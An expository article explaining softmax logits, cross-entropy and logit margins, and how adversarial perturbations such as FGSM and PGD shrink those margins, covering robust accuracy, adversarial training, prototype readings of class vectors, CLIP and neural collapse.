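# Logit margins in softmax classifiers and how adversarial perturbations change them

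## Logits, softmax and adversarial perturbations

A softmax classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a number called a logit for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Neural networks that label images usually work this way, and someone who knows the network can often change its prediction by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Because the prediction depends only on which logit is highest, a perturbation succeeds exactly when it raises a wrong class's logit above the right class's. Its success therefore depends on how far the right class's logit is above the others and how quickly changes to the input can shrink that gap.

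### From input to logits

A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns the output of the layer before it into a new representation. By the last layer, as Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, explain, the representation is abstract enough to yield a score for each class. It is convenient to cut the network at that point. Everything before the last layer is a feature extractor h, which maps an input x to a list of numbers, the feature vector h(x). The last layer is linear. For each class c it holds a class vector w_c, as long as the feature vector, and a single number b_c, the bias, and it computes

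z_c = w_c·h(x) + b_c

The dot product w_c·h(x) multiplies w_c and h(x) entry by entry and adds the results. The logit of class c is z_c, and the class vectors w_c form the rows of the last layer's weight matrix. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024), a theoretical paper on trained networks, starts from the same split between h(x) and the last layer.

In the simplest case there is no feature extractor, and h(x) is x. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in total, so each class vector in a linear classifier for such images has 3,072 entries.

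The split puts all of a deep network's nonlinearity into h. Classes a and b have equal logits where (w_a − w_b)·h + (b_a − b_b) = 0, which is a flat surface in feature space. The corresponding boundary in image space can curve in complicated ways because h is nonlinear. The vector w_c can be interpreted as a prototype (a typical pattern for class c to which the network compares the features) only under certain conditions.

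### Softmax and cross-entropy

Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_c = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

where K is the number of classes. The results are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a network gives an image the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 23.80, and the probabilities come out at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The table shows how they respond when every logit changes in the same way.

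| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Change | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | none | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| 13, 11, 10 | add 10 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 |
| 6, 2, 0 | double | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 |
| 1.5, 0.5, 0 | halve | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 |

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two probabilities is p_a/p_b = e^(z_a − z_b), so a lead of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 whether the logits are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. Because a single logit carries no information about the prediction by itself, the later analysis uses the logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. Adding the same vector v to every class vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it adds v·h(x) to every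 logit.

Unlike adding a constant to all the logits, doubling them changes the softmax probabilities. It doubles the gaps between the logits and makes the network more confident, but doesn't change the order of the classes or the prediction. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) study temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by a positive number β. The probabilities become equal as β shrinks towards zero, and all the probability moves to the top class as β grows. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes a predicted class, apart from shifts common to all classes, which softmax cancels. Two networks can therefore make the same prediction on every image while the gaps between their logits differ by a factor of a hundred. Softmax probabilities are a poor guide to how far one can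 trust a prediction, and Papernot and Frosst add that an attacker can often choose how confident a network is in its mistake.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. The standard choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. For one input with true class y it is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

and the training loss is the average over the training inputs. If the image above really shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.844, or 0.170. If it shows a dog the loss is 2.170, and if it shows a truck 3.170; these losses differ by exactly the gaps between the logits. Scale matters here too. Doubling the logits lowers the cat's loss from 0.170 to 0.021 although the prediction was already right, whereas it raises the dog's from 2.170 to 4.021. Mattei and Loureiro show that on a data set without a single error the loss keeps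 falling as β grows, while one error is enough to give β a finite best value. A network that already classifies all its training data correctly can therefore go on reducing its loss just by inflating its logits.

### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that deep image classifiers are vulnerable to tiny, deliberately chosen changes, and named the altered images adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to 2004 work on linear spam filters. It credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding, also in 2013, that gradient-based optimisation produces such inputs.

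A perturbation δ changes the network's input from x to x + δ. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended classifiers, defines an adversarial perturbation as successful if the class with the highest logit at x + δ is not the true class y and δ belongs to a set of allowed perturbations. Researchers choose this set so that every perturbation in it leaves the true label unchanged. Without the second condition, an attacker could redraw a 3 as an 8 and count the classifier's correct answer of 8 as an error.

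An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular class t that the attacker chose in advance. The targeted attack is harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) note that running a targeted attack against each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image gives an untargeted attack. Because the choice of target affects how robust a network appears, they distinguish between a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target for each image.

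There are also two ways to pose the attacker's problem. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ that makes the network output a chosen label while keeping x + δ a valid image. The size of the smallest such δ over all wrong labels is the input margin, which depends on the image and the network. The other way is to fix a maximum size, the perturbation budget ε, and ask whether any δ within it succeeds. The attacks described below assume what NIST calls white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and can compute how each logit responds to each pixel. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it to test a model against the worst case.

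### Datasets, norms and budgets

Three image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger, with millions of photographs (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*), and robustness studies normally use its 1,000-class version.

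To say that a perturbation is small one needs a norm, a rule that turns the list δ into a single size. Two norms dominate:

- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ_1² + δ_2² + …). It limits the total change and lets an attacker concentrate that change on a few pixels.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|. It limits each value separately and lets an attacker change all of them at once.

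Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 steps, or about 0.031 on the rescaled range, so a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of the stored image. That precision is one step here, and a budget of 8/255 allows changes up to eight times as large.

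The usual budgets, which Croce and colleagues adopted for their benchmark, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Bunzel (2026) still uses them to compare defended models in *VanillaBench*. For MNIST, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a much larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is less extreme than it seems, because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. They also point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which makes robust classification impossible.

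Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Spread evenly over the image, the same ℓ2 budget changes each value by only about 2.3/255. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without its norm and budget. Neither norm matches human perception well, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and Croce and colleagues treat resistance to these small perturbations as necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

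### FGSM and PGD

Most attacks search for δ by following a gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each colour value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. These attacks keep the weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss, whereas training uses gradients to change the weights and lower the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

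x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so almost every colour value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The size of each entry is discarded because an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value separately. If the loss were a linear function of the image, the attacker would increase it most by changing every value by the full ε. For a targeted attack, the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), which lowers the loss for the target label t instead of raising it for the true label.

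FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one gradient. Its weakness is that it uses the gradient at x for the whole distance ε, although in a deep network the gradient may change direction well before the end of that step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each. For an ℓ∞ budget, it runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting image x⁰ by adding to x a random perturbation within the budget.
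2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xᵗ, using the true label y.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: wherever a value now differs from the original by more than ε, pull it back to the edge of the allowed range, and clip anything outside the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In one line, with Π for the projection,

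xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, a random start might move the red value of 120 from the earlier example to 125. If the gradient stays positive, the first step takes it to 127 and the second to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks against this attack with seven steps of size 2. Those steps can move a value by up to 14 units, enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the middle but not to cross its full width of 16.

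With a single step, α = ε and no random start, PGD reduces to FGSM. PGD with several steps and no random start is called the basic iterative method (BIM) or iterative FGSM. The random start matters because the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks within the budget, so an attacker can restart PGD from several points and keep the best result. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

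The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing because the attack increases the loss. It comes from describing the method as gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. An image that the model misclassifies without any attack also counts as a failure here, because a perturbation of size zero is within the budget, so robust accuracy, properly measured, cannot exceed clean accuracy.

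Ideally, robust accuracy would count an image as safe only if no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is generally infeasible, and that for the usual norms it is NP-hard even for very shallow networks. Running an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. A badly chosen step size or too few steps can loosen the bound and make a weak model look more robust than it is. The benchmark by Croce and colleagues therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that run one after another, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can succeed for a given image, but this bound is often far too low.

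Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. In place of the ordinary loss, the training procedure minimises the worst loss within the budget. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice one alternates between them: for each batch of training images, run PGD against the current network, then update the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Since the network changes at every update, the perturbations have to be computed afresh each time, and with a seven-step attack each update requires seven extra gradient computations. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used FGSM for the inner step, which needs only one.

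## When a logit measures similarity to a class prototype

People often interpret the class vector w_c as a template for class c, and the logit as how well an input matches that template. The blog post *Classifiers as generators* applies this reading to a classifier of handwritten digits, treating each class vector as the centre of a cluster of features and its dot product with an image's features as a similarity score. This reading is partly right, because a dot product grows as two vectors turn towards the same direction. But a positive dot product also grows when either vector gets longer, and the logit includes a bias b_c that does not depend on the input.

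### From dot products to distances

The squared distance between two vectors expands to ‖w − h‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖h‖² − 2w·h, where ‖·‖ is ordinary ℓ2 length. Rearranging gives

w·h = ½(‖w‖² + ‖h‖² − ‖w − h‖²)

and substituting this into the formula for the logit gives

z_c = −½‖w_c − h‖² + ½‖h‖² + (b_c + ½‖w_c‖²)

The first term falls as the features move away from the class vector. The second is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The bracket depends on the class but not on the input, so it adds a fixed offset to each class's logit. If this offset is the same for every class, so that b_c = −½‖w_c‖² plus a shared constant, the class whose vector is nearest to the features always has the highest logit. The gap between two logits is then exactly half the difference between the two squared distances.

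If the head starts of classes a and b differ, the boundary between them is still flat and perpendicular to the line joining w_a and w_b, but it shifts from the midpoint towards the class with the smaller head start. If that class is b, a large enough difference moves the boundary past w_b, and features exactly equal to w_b are then labelled a.

There is more than one way to measure similarity. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them, while Euclidean distance also depends on their lengths. Suppose an image has features h = (4, 2), the biases are zero, and the class vectors are as follows.

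| Class | Class vector | Dot product with h | Cosine with h | Distance from h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (6, −1) | 22 | 0.81 | 3.61 |
| dog | (2, 1) | 10 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| truck | (3, 2) | 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three measures give three different classes. Cat has the largest dot product, mainly because its vector is long. Dog points in the same direction as h, and truck is nearest. A softmax classifier uses the dot product and predicts cat. With biases of −½‖w_c‖² (−18.5, −2.5 and −6.5 for cat, dog and truck), the logits would be 3.5, 7.5 and 9.5, and the classifier would predict truck, the nearest class. If all the class vectors have the same length, the three measures always agree.

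### Class vectors are not unique

Adding the same vector v to every class vector leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model's predictions therefore determine only the differences between class vectors, such as w_a − w_b, and the differences between biases.

Cosines and distances do change, however. Subtracting (4, 0) from each vector in the table gives (2, −1) for cat, (−2, 1) for dog and (−1, 2) for truck. The logits become 6, −6 and 0, each 16 lower than before, so the probabilities stay the same. All three vectors now have length √5, so cat, which has the largest dot product, also has the largest cosine and is the nearest class. Before the subtraction, truck was the nearest.

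A shift of this kind usually exists. It must be a vector v for which b_c + ½‖w_c + v‖² is equal for all K classes. Expanding the square and cancelling the ‖v‖² terms leaves K − 1 linear equations in v. These have a solution whenever the K − 1 differences between the first class vector and the others are linearly independent, as they typically are if the feature vector has at least K − 1 entries. Almost any softmax classifier with that many features is therefore a nearest-prototype classifier for some choice of prototypes, so we learn very little from the fact that prototypes exist. The interesting claim is that the prototypes resemble members of their classes.

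Training determines which of the equivalent sets a network ends up with. For one training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_c is (p_c − 1)h if c is the true class and p_c·h otherwise. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these gradients add up to zero, so plain gradient descent on the loss never changes the sum of the class vectors. Any shared component in the random starting weights stays there unless something else removes it, such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* that with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and weight decay, the sum of the class vectors goes to zero exponentially fast.

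Training a deep network also shapes the features, so different combinations of features and class vectors can produce the same logits. If one doubles every feature and halves every class vector, the logits stay the same but all distances between features double. The logits also stay the same if one stretches feature space in only some directions and shrinks the class vectors to match. Distances and angles in feature space thus depend partly on how the network happens to scale its features.

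### Gaussian classes: the template is not the average member

One might expect the best template for a class to be its average member. A standard statistical model, the one behind linear discriminant analysis, shows when this is true. Suppose that the features of class c follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ_c, and that all classes share the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Let π_c be the share of inputs that belong to class c. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of class c given h is, up to a term that is the same for all classes,

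log π_c − ½(h − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ_c)

Multiplying out the product gives three kinds of term. The quadratic term −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h does not involve the class, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is linear in h, and it has the form of a logit with

w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = log π_c − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

A softmax classifier with these weights gives the exact probabilities. If Σ is the identity matrix, so that all features vary equally and independently, w_c is the class mean. If the classes are also equally common, the bias is −½‖w_c‖² plus a constant, which again satisfies the nearest-prototype condition. For any other Σ, the formula multiplies the mean by Σ⁻¹, which gives large weights to directions in which the features vary little.

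For example, two classes might have means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with features that vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both features are equally informative, since each mean lies one standard deviation from zero in both. The variances are 1 and 0.01, so the class vector for the first class is (1, 10). It weights the second feature ten times as heavily as the first, even though the second feature is a tenth the size of the first in the class mean. A change of 0.1 in the second feature therefore moves the logit as much as a change of 1 in the first.

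Correlated features can take the template even further from the average. Suppose the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The second feature averages 0 in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about the class. Yet the class vector for the first class is about (5.3, −4.7), because the second feature reveals most of the random variation in the first, which the classifier can then subtract. Someone who looked only at the class vector could wrongly conclude that members of the first class tend to have a negative second feature.

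Real image features are not Gaussian, but this kind of correlation is common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and the difference between them varies little. A linear classifier trained on pixels may therefore put large weights on fine detail that barely shows in the average image of a class.

### CLIP, a prototype classifier by construction

In some models, a logit literally measures similarity to a class prototype. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. Training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its own text, and lowered it for mismatched pairs.

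To classify an image, one writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and computes its embedding. The logit for a class is the cosine similarity between the image embedding and that class's text embedding, multiplied by a scale factor learned in training. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a softmax classifier with no biases, in which all feature vectors and class vectors have length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos, so the text embedding with the highest cosine similarity is also the nearest to the image embedding, and the classifier automatically meets the nearest-prototype condition.

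The scale factor affects the probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, and at that value a cosine lead of 0.02 becomes a logit lead of 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. CLIP can therefore make a confident prediction from a small difference in similarity.

CLIP's prototypes come from text rather than labelled images, so ambiguous class names cause problems. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. On ImageNet, the template "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the class name alone, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. The best model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. But on most datasets, a linear classifier trained with labels on the same image features was 10 to 25 points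 more accurate than the text prototypes, so the embedding of a class's name is usually not the best class vector, even in CLIP's own feature space.

### Neural collapse

An ordinary classifier's class vectors need not have equal lengths or align with the class means, but long training can bring them close to this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured three network architectures on seven datasets while training continued after the error on the training images had reached zero. They found that the features and class vectors then moved towards a highly regular pattern, which they named neural collapse.

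The pattern has four properties. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses μ_c for the mean feature vector of class c and μ_G for the mean over all classes, each with the same number of training images.

- **NC1, variability collapse.** The features of every training image in class c converge to μ_c.
- **NC2, the simplex.** The centred means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1).
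- **NC3, self-duality.** Each class vector w_c comes to point in the same direction as μ_c − μ_G.
- **NC4, nearest class mean.** The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to h.

The centred means add up to zero, and if they have equal lengths, they still do after each is scaled to length 1. If every pair has cosine a, the squared length of the scaled means' sum is K + K(K − 1)a, and setting this to zero gives a = −1/(K − 1). A squared length cannot be negative, so K directions cannot all be further apart than this. The angle is 120 degrees with three classes, 96.4 degrees with ten and about 90.06 degrees with 1,000. The arrangement needs at least K − 1 feature dimensions.

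In complete collapse, the mean of a class's training features, after subtracting the overall mean, points in the same direction as its class vector. The Gaussian model does not guarantee this alignment. Each training image also has one high logit, for its own class, and equal logits for all the wrong classes.

### How far real networks collapse

Attacks target new inputs, so it matters whether test images collapse as well. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of image network on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. They measured the spread of features around their class means relative to the spread of the means. This ratio became very small on training images in many cases, but on test images it levelled off well above zero in every case. When they increased the CIFAR-10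 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread on test images fell, while the final spread on training images rose.

Other researchers describe the same behaviour differently, saying in AIhub's interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) that collapse does occur on test data but "at a much slower rate". Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Hui and colleagues use "collapse" only for a spread that would vanish if training on a fixed dataset continued forever, which no finite experiment can settle. They also argue that full collapse of test features onto the correct class means is implausible, because even a network trained on only ten images would then contain a perfect classifier. The dispute matters little for attacks on test images, because under either account the features of those images are still spread out after a normal amount of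 training.

Large datasets show less collapse even on their training data. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the typical distance of features from their class mean by the length of that mean. The ratio was about 0.00075 for a network they trained on MNIST. For ImageNet, where they cite measurements by Cui and colleagues, it was about 0.33, more than 400 times as large. The ImageNet class vectors had roughly equal lengths but unequal angles, with easy classes further from the others than hard classes were. Zhu and colleagues attribute the incomplete collapse to the difficulty of the task and two common training practices, stopping early and augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) similarly reports no strong evidence of feature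 collapse within the usual number of training steps on two image datasets and two text datasets.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how close a network comes to collapse. Zhao and colleagues trained about 3,900 small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. Networks trained with SGD or with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, came close to collapse, but those trained with AdamW did not. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before adjusting the step sizes, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights directly. In one comparison on the clothing pictures, the mismatch between class vectors and class means fell during training by 75% with SGD and 80% with Adam, but by only 45% with AdamW. It fell by only 44% with SGD using AdamW's form of weight decay, so the adaptive step sizes can't be the whole explanation.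 Zhao and colleagues also found pairs of runs that ended with almost the same training loss but quite different geometry.

In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the loss. A network trained with cross-entropy can shrink its class vectors and lengthen its features without changing any logit, so neither the loss nor a penalty on the size of the class vectors determines a single geometry. They therefore scale all features and class vectors to length 1 during training, much as CLIP does. With two losses of this type, they reached at least 95% on their measures of collapse on four benchmarks, including ImageNet. Su and colleagues found that adversarial training also produces collapse, but they found much less of it with TRADES, an alternative method that penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images.

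The prototype reading can be nearly right even without full collapse. In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) took five networks trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 21,841 classes, and tested them on the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet. They compared the normal logits with a classifier that uses only the cosine between the features and each class vector, ignoring biases and vector lengths.

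| Network | Normal logits | Cosine only |
|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 82.71% | 82.10% |
| CAFormer | 80.81% | 80.28% |
| ConvFormer | 80.76% | 80.08% |
| ConvNeXt | 83.29% | 82.67% |
| TinyViT | 82.31% | 81.30% |

Accuracy fell by about half a point to one point. This is good evidence that classification in large trained networks depends mostly on the direction of the class vectors, although Méndez and colleagues acknowledge that such training does not fully meet the conditions for neural collapse. The result does not show that class vectors are averages of their classes. Méndez and colleagues also checked, in one of the networks, whether classes with similar names were neighbours in feature space. The class vectors agreed better with the text embeddings of the names than averages of up to 50 images per class did. A class vector may therefore represent its class well without being the average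 of its images.

### Similarity in feature space and to the eye

Where these conditions roughly hold, a high logit relative to the others means that an image's features are closer to that class's prototype than to the rest, though they may still be far from it. For example, suppose two classes with prototypes (1, 0) and (−1, 0) meet the nearest-prototype condition. Features at (1, 0) coincide with the first prototype, and the first class's logit is higher by 2. Features at (1, 100) are far from both prototypes, with squared distances of 10,000 and 10,004, but the logit difference is still 2 and the probabilities are the same.

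Closeness in feature space also doesn't guarantee a resemblance that a person would see. The feature extractor maps many different images to similar features, and some of these images may look nothing alike. *Classifiers as generators* includes an image made by adjusting pixels to raise the probability of "zero". The classifier labels it a zero with 99.9% certainty, although it does not look like one. Images that look like noise can also score highly for a class, and small perturbations can move a photograph's features from near one class mean to near another. CLIP is just as vulnerable, even though its logits are similarities by construction. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes it as highly vulnerable to imperceptible perturbations. After a successful attack, a photograph can still look like a dog to a person while its embedding is closest to that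 of "a photo of a truck".

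## The logit margin and what it guarantees

The logit margin of an input x with true class y is

m(x) = z_y − max z_j, where the maximum runs over all classes j other than y

The logit margin m is positive exactly when the true class has the highest logit, meaning the classifier is right. It is negative when another class has a higher logit, and zero when the true class ties with another class for the highest. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) count a tie as an error in *MMA Training*.

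Suppose a network gives one photograph of a cat the logits 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, and gives a second photograph of a cat the logits 8, 9 and 0. The first photograph has a margin of 2, and the network classifies it correctly. The second photograph's cat logit is 5 higher, but its margin is −1, so the network classifies it as a dog.

Some researchers use the predicted class in place of the true one. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines the logit margin as the difference between the two largest logits, which is never negative and requires no label. The two definitions agree whenever the prediction is correct. For the second cat photograph, the true-class margin is negative but the label-free margin is +1. The true-class margin also applies to language models that answer multiple-choice questions, where *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and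 colleagues, 2026) treats each answer option as a class.

### Margin, probability and loss

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(z_y) gives

p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−(z_y − z_j)))

where the sum runs over the K − 1 wrong classes. The strongest rival contributes e^(−m), and no other class contributes more, so the sum lies between e^(−m) and (K − 1)e^(−m). Therefore

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) ≤ p_y ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

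The probability reaches the lower end when all the wrong classes have the same logit, as they do after complete neural collapse. It approaches the upper end when one wrong class has a much higher logit than the others.

| Margin | Lowest p_y, 10 classes | Lowest p_y, 1,000 classes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.993 |
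| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.957 | 0.99995 |

With 1,000 classes, a network can classify an image correctly while giving the true class a probability below 1%. Margin and probability can also rank two images in opposite orders. An image with a margin of 3 has a true-class probability of about 0.02 if the other 999 logits are equal, whereas an image with a margin of 2 has a probability of about 0.88 if all but one of the other logits are far lower. A true-class probability above one half guarantees a correct prediction, but many correct predictions have a lower probability.

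Ding and colleagues also use a soft version of the margin, which replaces the highest rival logit with the logarithm of the rivals' summed exponentials. The soft margin equals the log-odds of the true class, log(p_y/(1 − p_y)), and lies between m − log(K − 1) and m. The two margins therefore differ by at most 2.2 with ten classes and 6.9 with 1,000. They train with the soft version because the gradient of the ordinary margin jumps whenever a different rival class comes to have the highest logit.

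Cross-entropy is −log p_y, so the same rearrangement gives

L = log(1 + Σ e^(−(z_y − z_j)))

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) points out that the loss in this form decreases as the gaps between the true class and every other class grow. No finite gap brings the loss to zero. Once all the gaps are large, the loss is close to the sum of the exponentials, and widening every gap by 1 divides the loss by about 2.7. The benefit of a larger margin therefore shrinks but never disappears.

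A network that already makes no training errors can keep increasing its logit margins by moving its boundaries away from the training images or by scaling up its logits. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, note that cross-entropy reaches its minimum only as the weights grow without limit. When they trained a small fully connected network on a one-dimensional relative of MNIST, the strongest response of its outputs to changes in the training inputs grew 63-fold over training. Cross-entropy cannot be the only cause, since they saw similar growth with a squared-error loss. A margin that grows during training may therefore come with outputs that are much more sensitive to changes in the input.

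### Logit, feature and input margins

A logit margin is a difference between scores, whereas an attacker has to cover a distance. The distance is easy to calculate in feature space, where the boundary between classes y and j is flat. Moving the features straight towards that boundary closes the gap z_y − z_j at a rate of ‖w_y − w_j‖ per unit of distance. For a correctly classified input, the feature margin is therefore

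min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

In the earlier example with features (4, 2) and no biases, the logits are 22 for cat, 16 for truck and 10 for dog. The class vectors for cat and truck are (6, −1) and (3, 2), which are 4.24 apart, so the boundary between the two classes is 6/4.24, or 1.41, from the features. The nearest point on it is (3, 3), where both logits equal 15. The boundary between cat and dog is 2.68 from the features.

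The nearest boundary doesn't always belong to the runner-up class. If the runner-up trails by 2 and its class vector is 1 away from the true class's, its boundary is at distance 2. A third class that trails by 3 but has a class vector 3 away has a nearer boundary, at distance 1. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the logit margin is a fixed multiple of the feature margin when all the class vectors are equally far apart. Complete neural collapse makes them equally far apart, but the ImageNet class vectors that Zhu and colleagues describe have unequal angles between them, so for large networks the two margins are at best roughly proportional.

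The input margin is the size of the smallest image change that alters the prediction, so it determines whether an attack within a given budget can succeed. As with robust accuracy, computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks in general, and a successful attack gives only an upper bound. The feature margin cannot replace it because a tiny change to the image may move the features a long way, and there may be no image whose features lie at the nearest boundary point.

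The three margins also respond differently when someone rescales a network without changing any of its predictions.

| Change to the network | Logit margin | Feature margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the last layer's weights and biases by 10 | 10 times larger | same | same |
| Double the features and halve the class vectors | same | twice as large | same |

Multiplying the last layer by ten turns a margin of 2 into one of 20. As with the doubled logits earlier, every prediction stays the same, so the same perturbations fool the network. We therefore can't tell which of two networks is harder to attack just because one has a margin of 20 and the other has a margin of 2. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when flagging predictions that were correct but fragile. Raw margins varied across models and tasks, so they set a separate threshold for each, at a chosen percentile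 of the margins on held-out perturbed examples.

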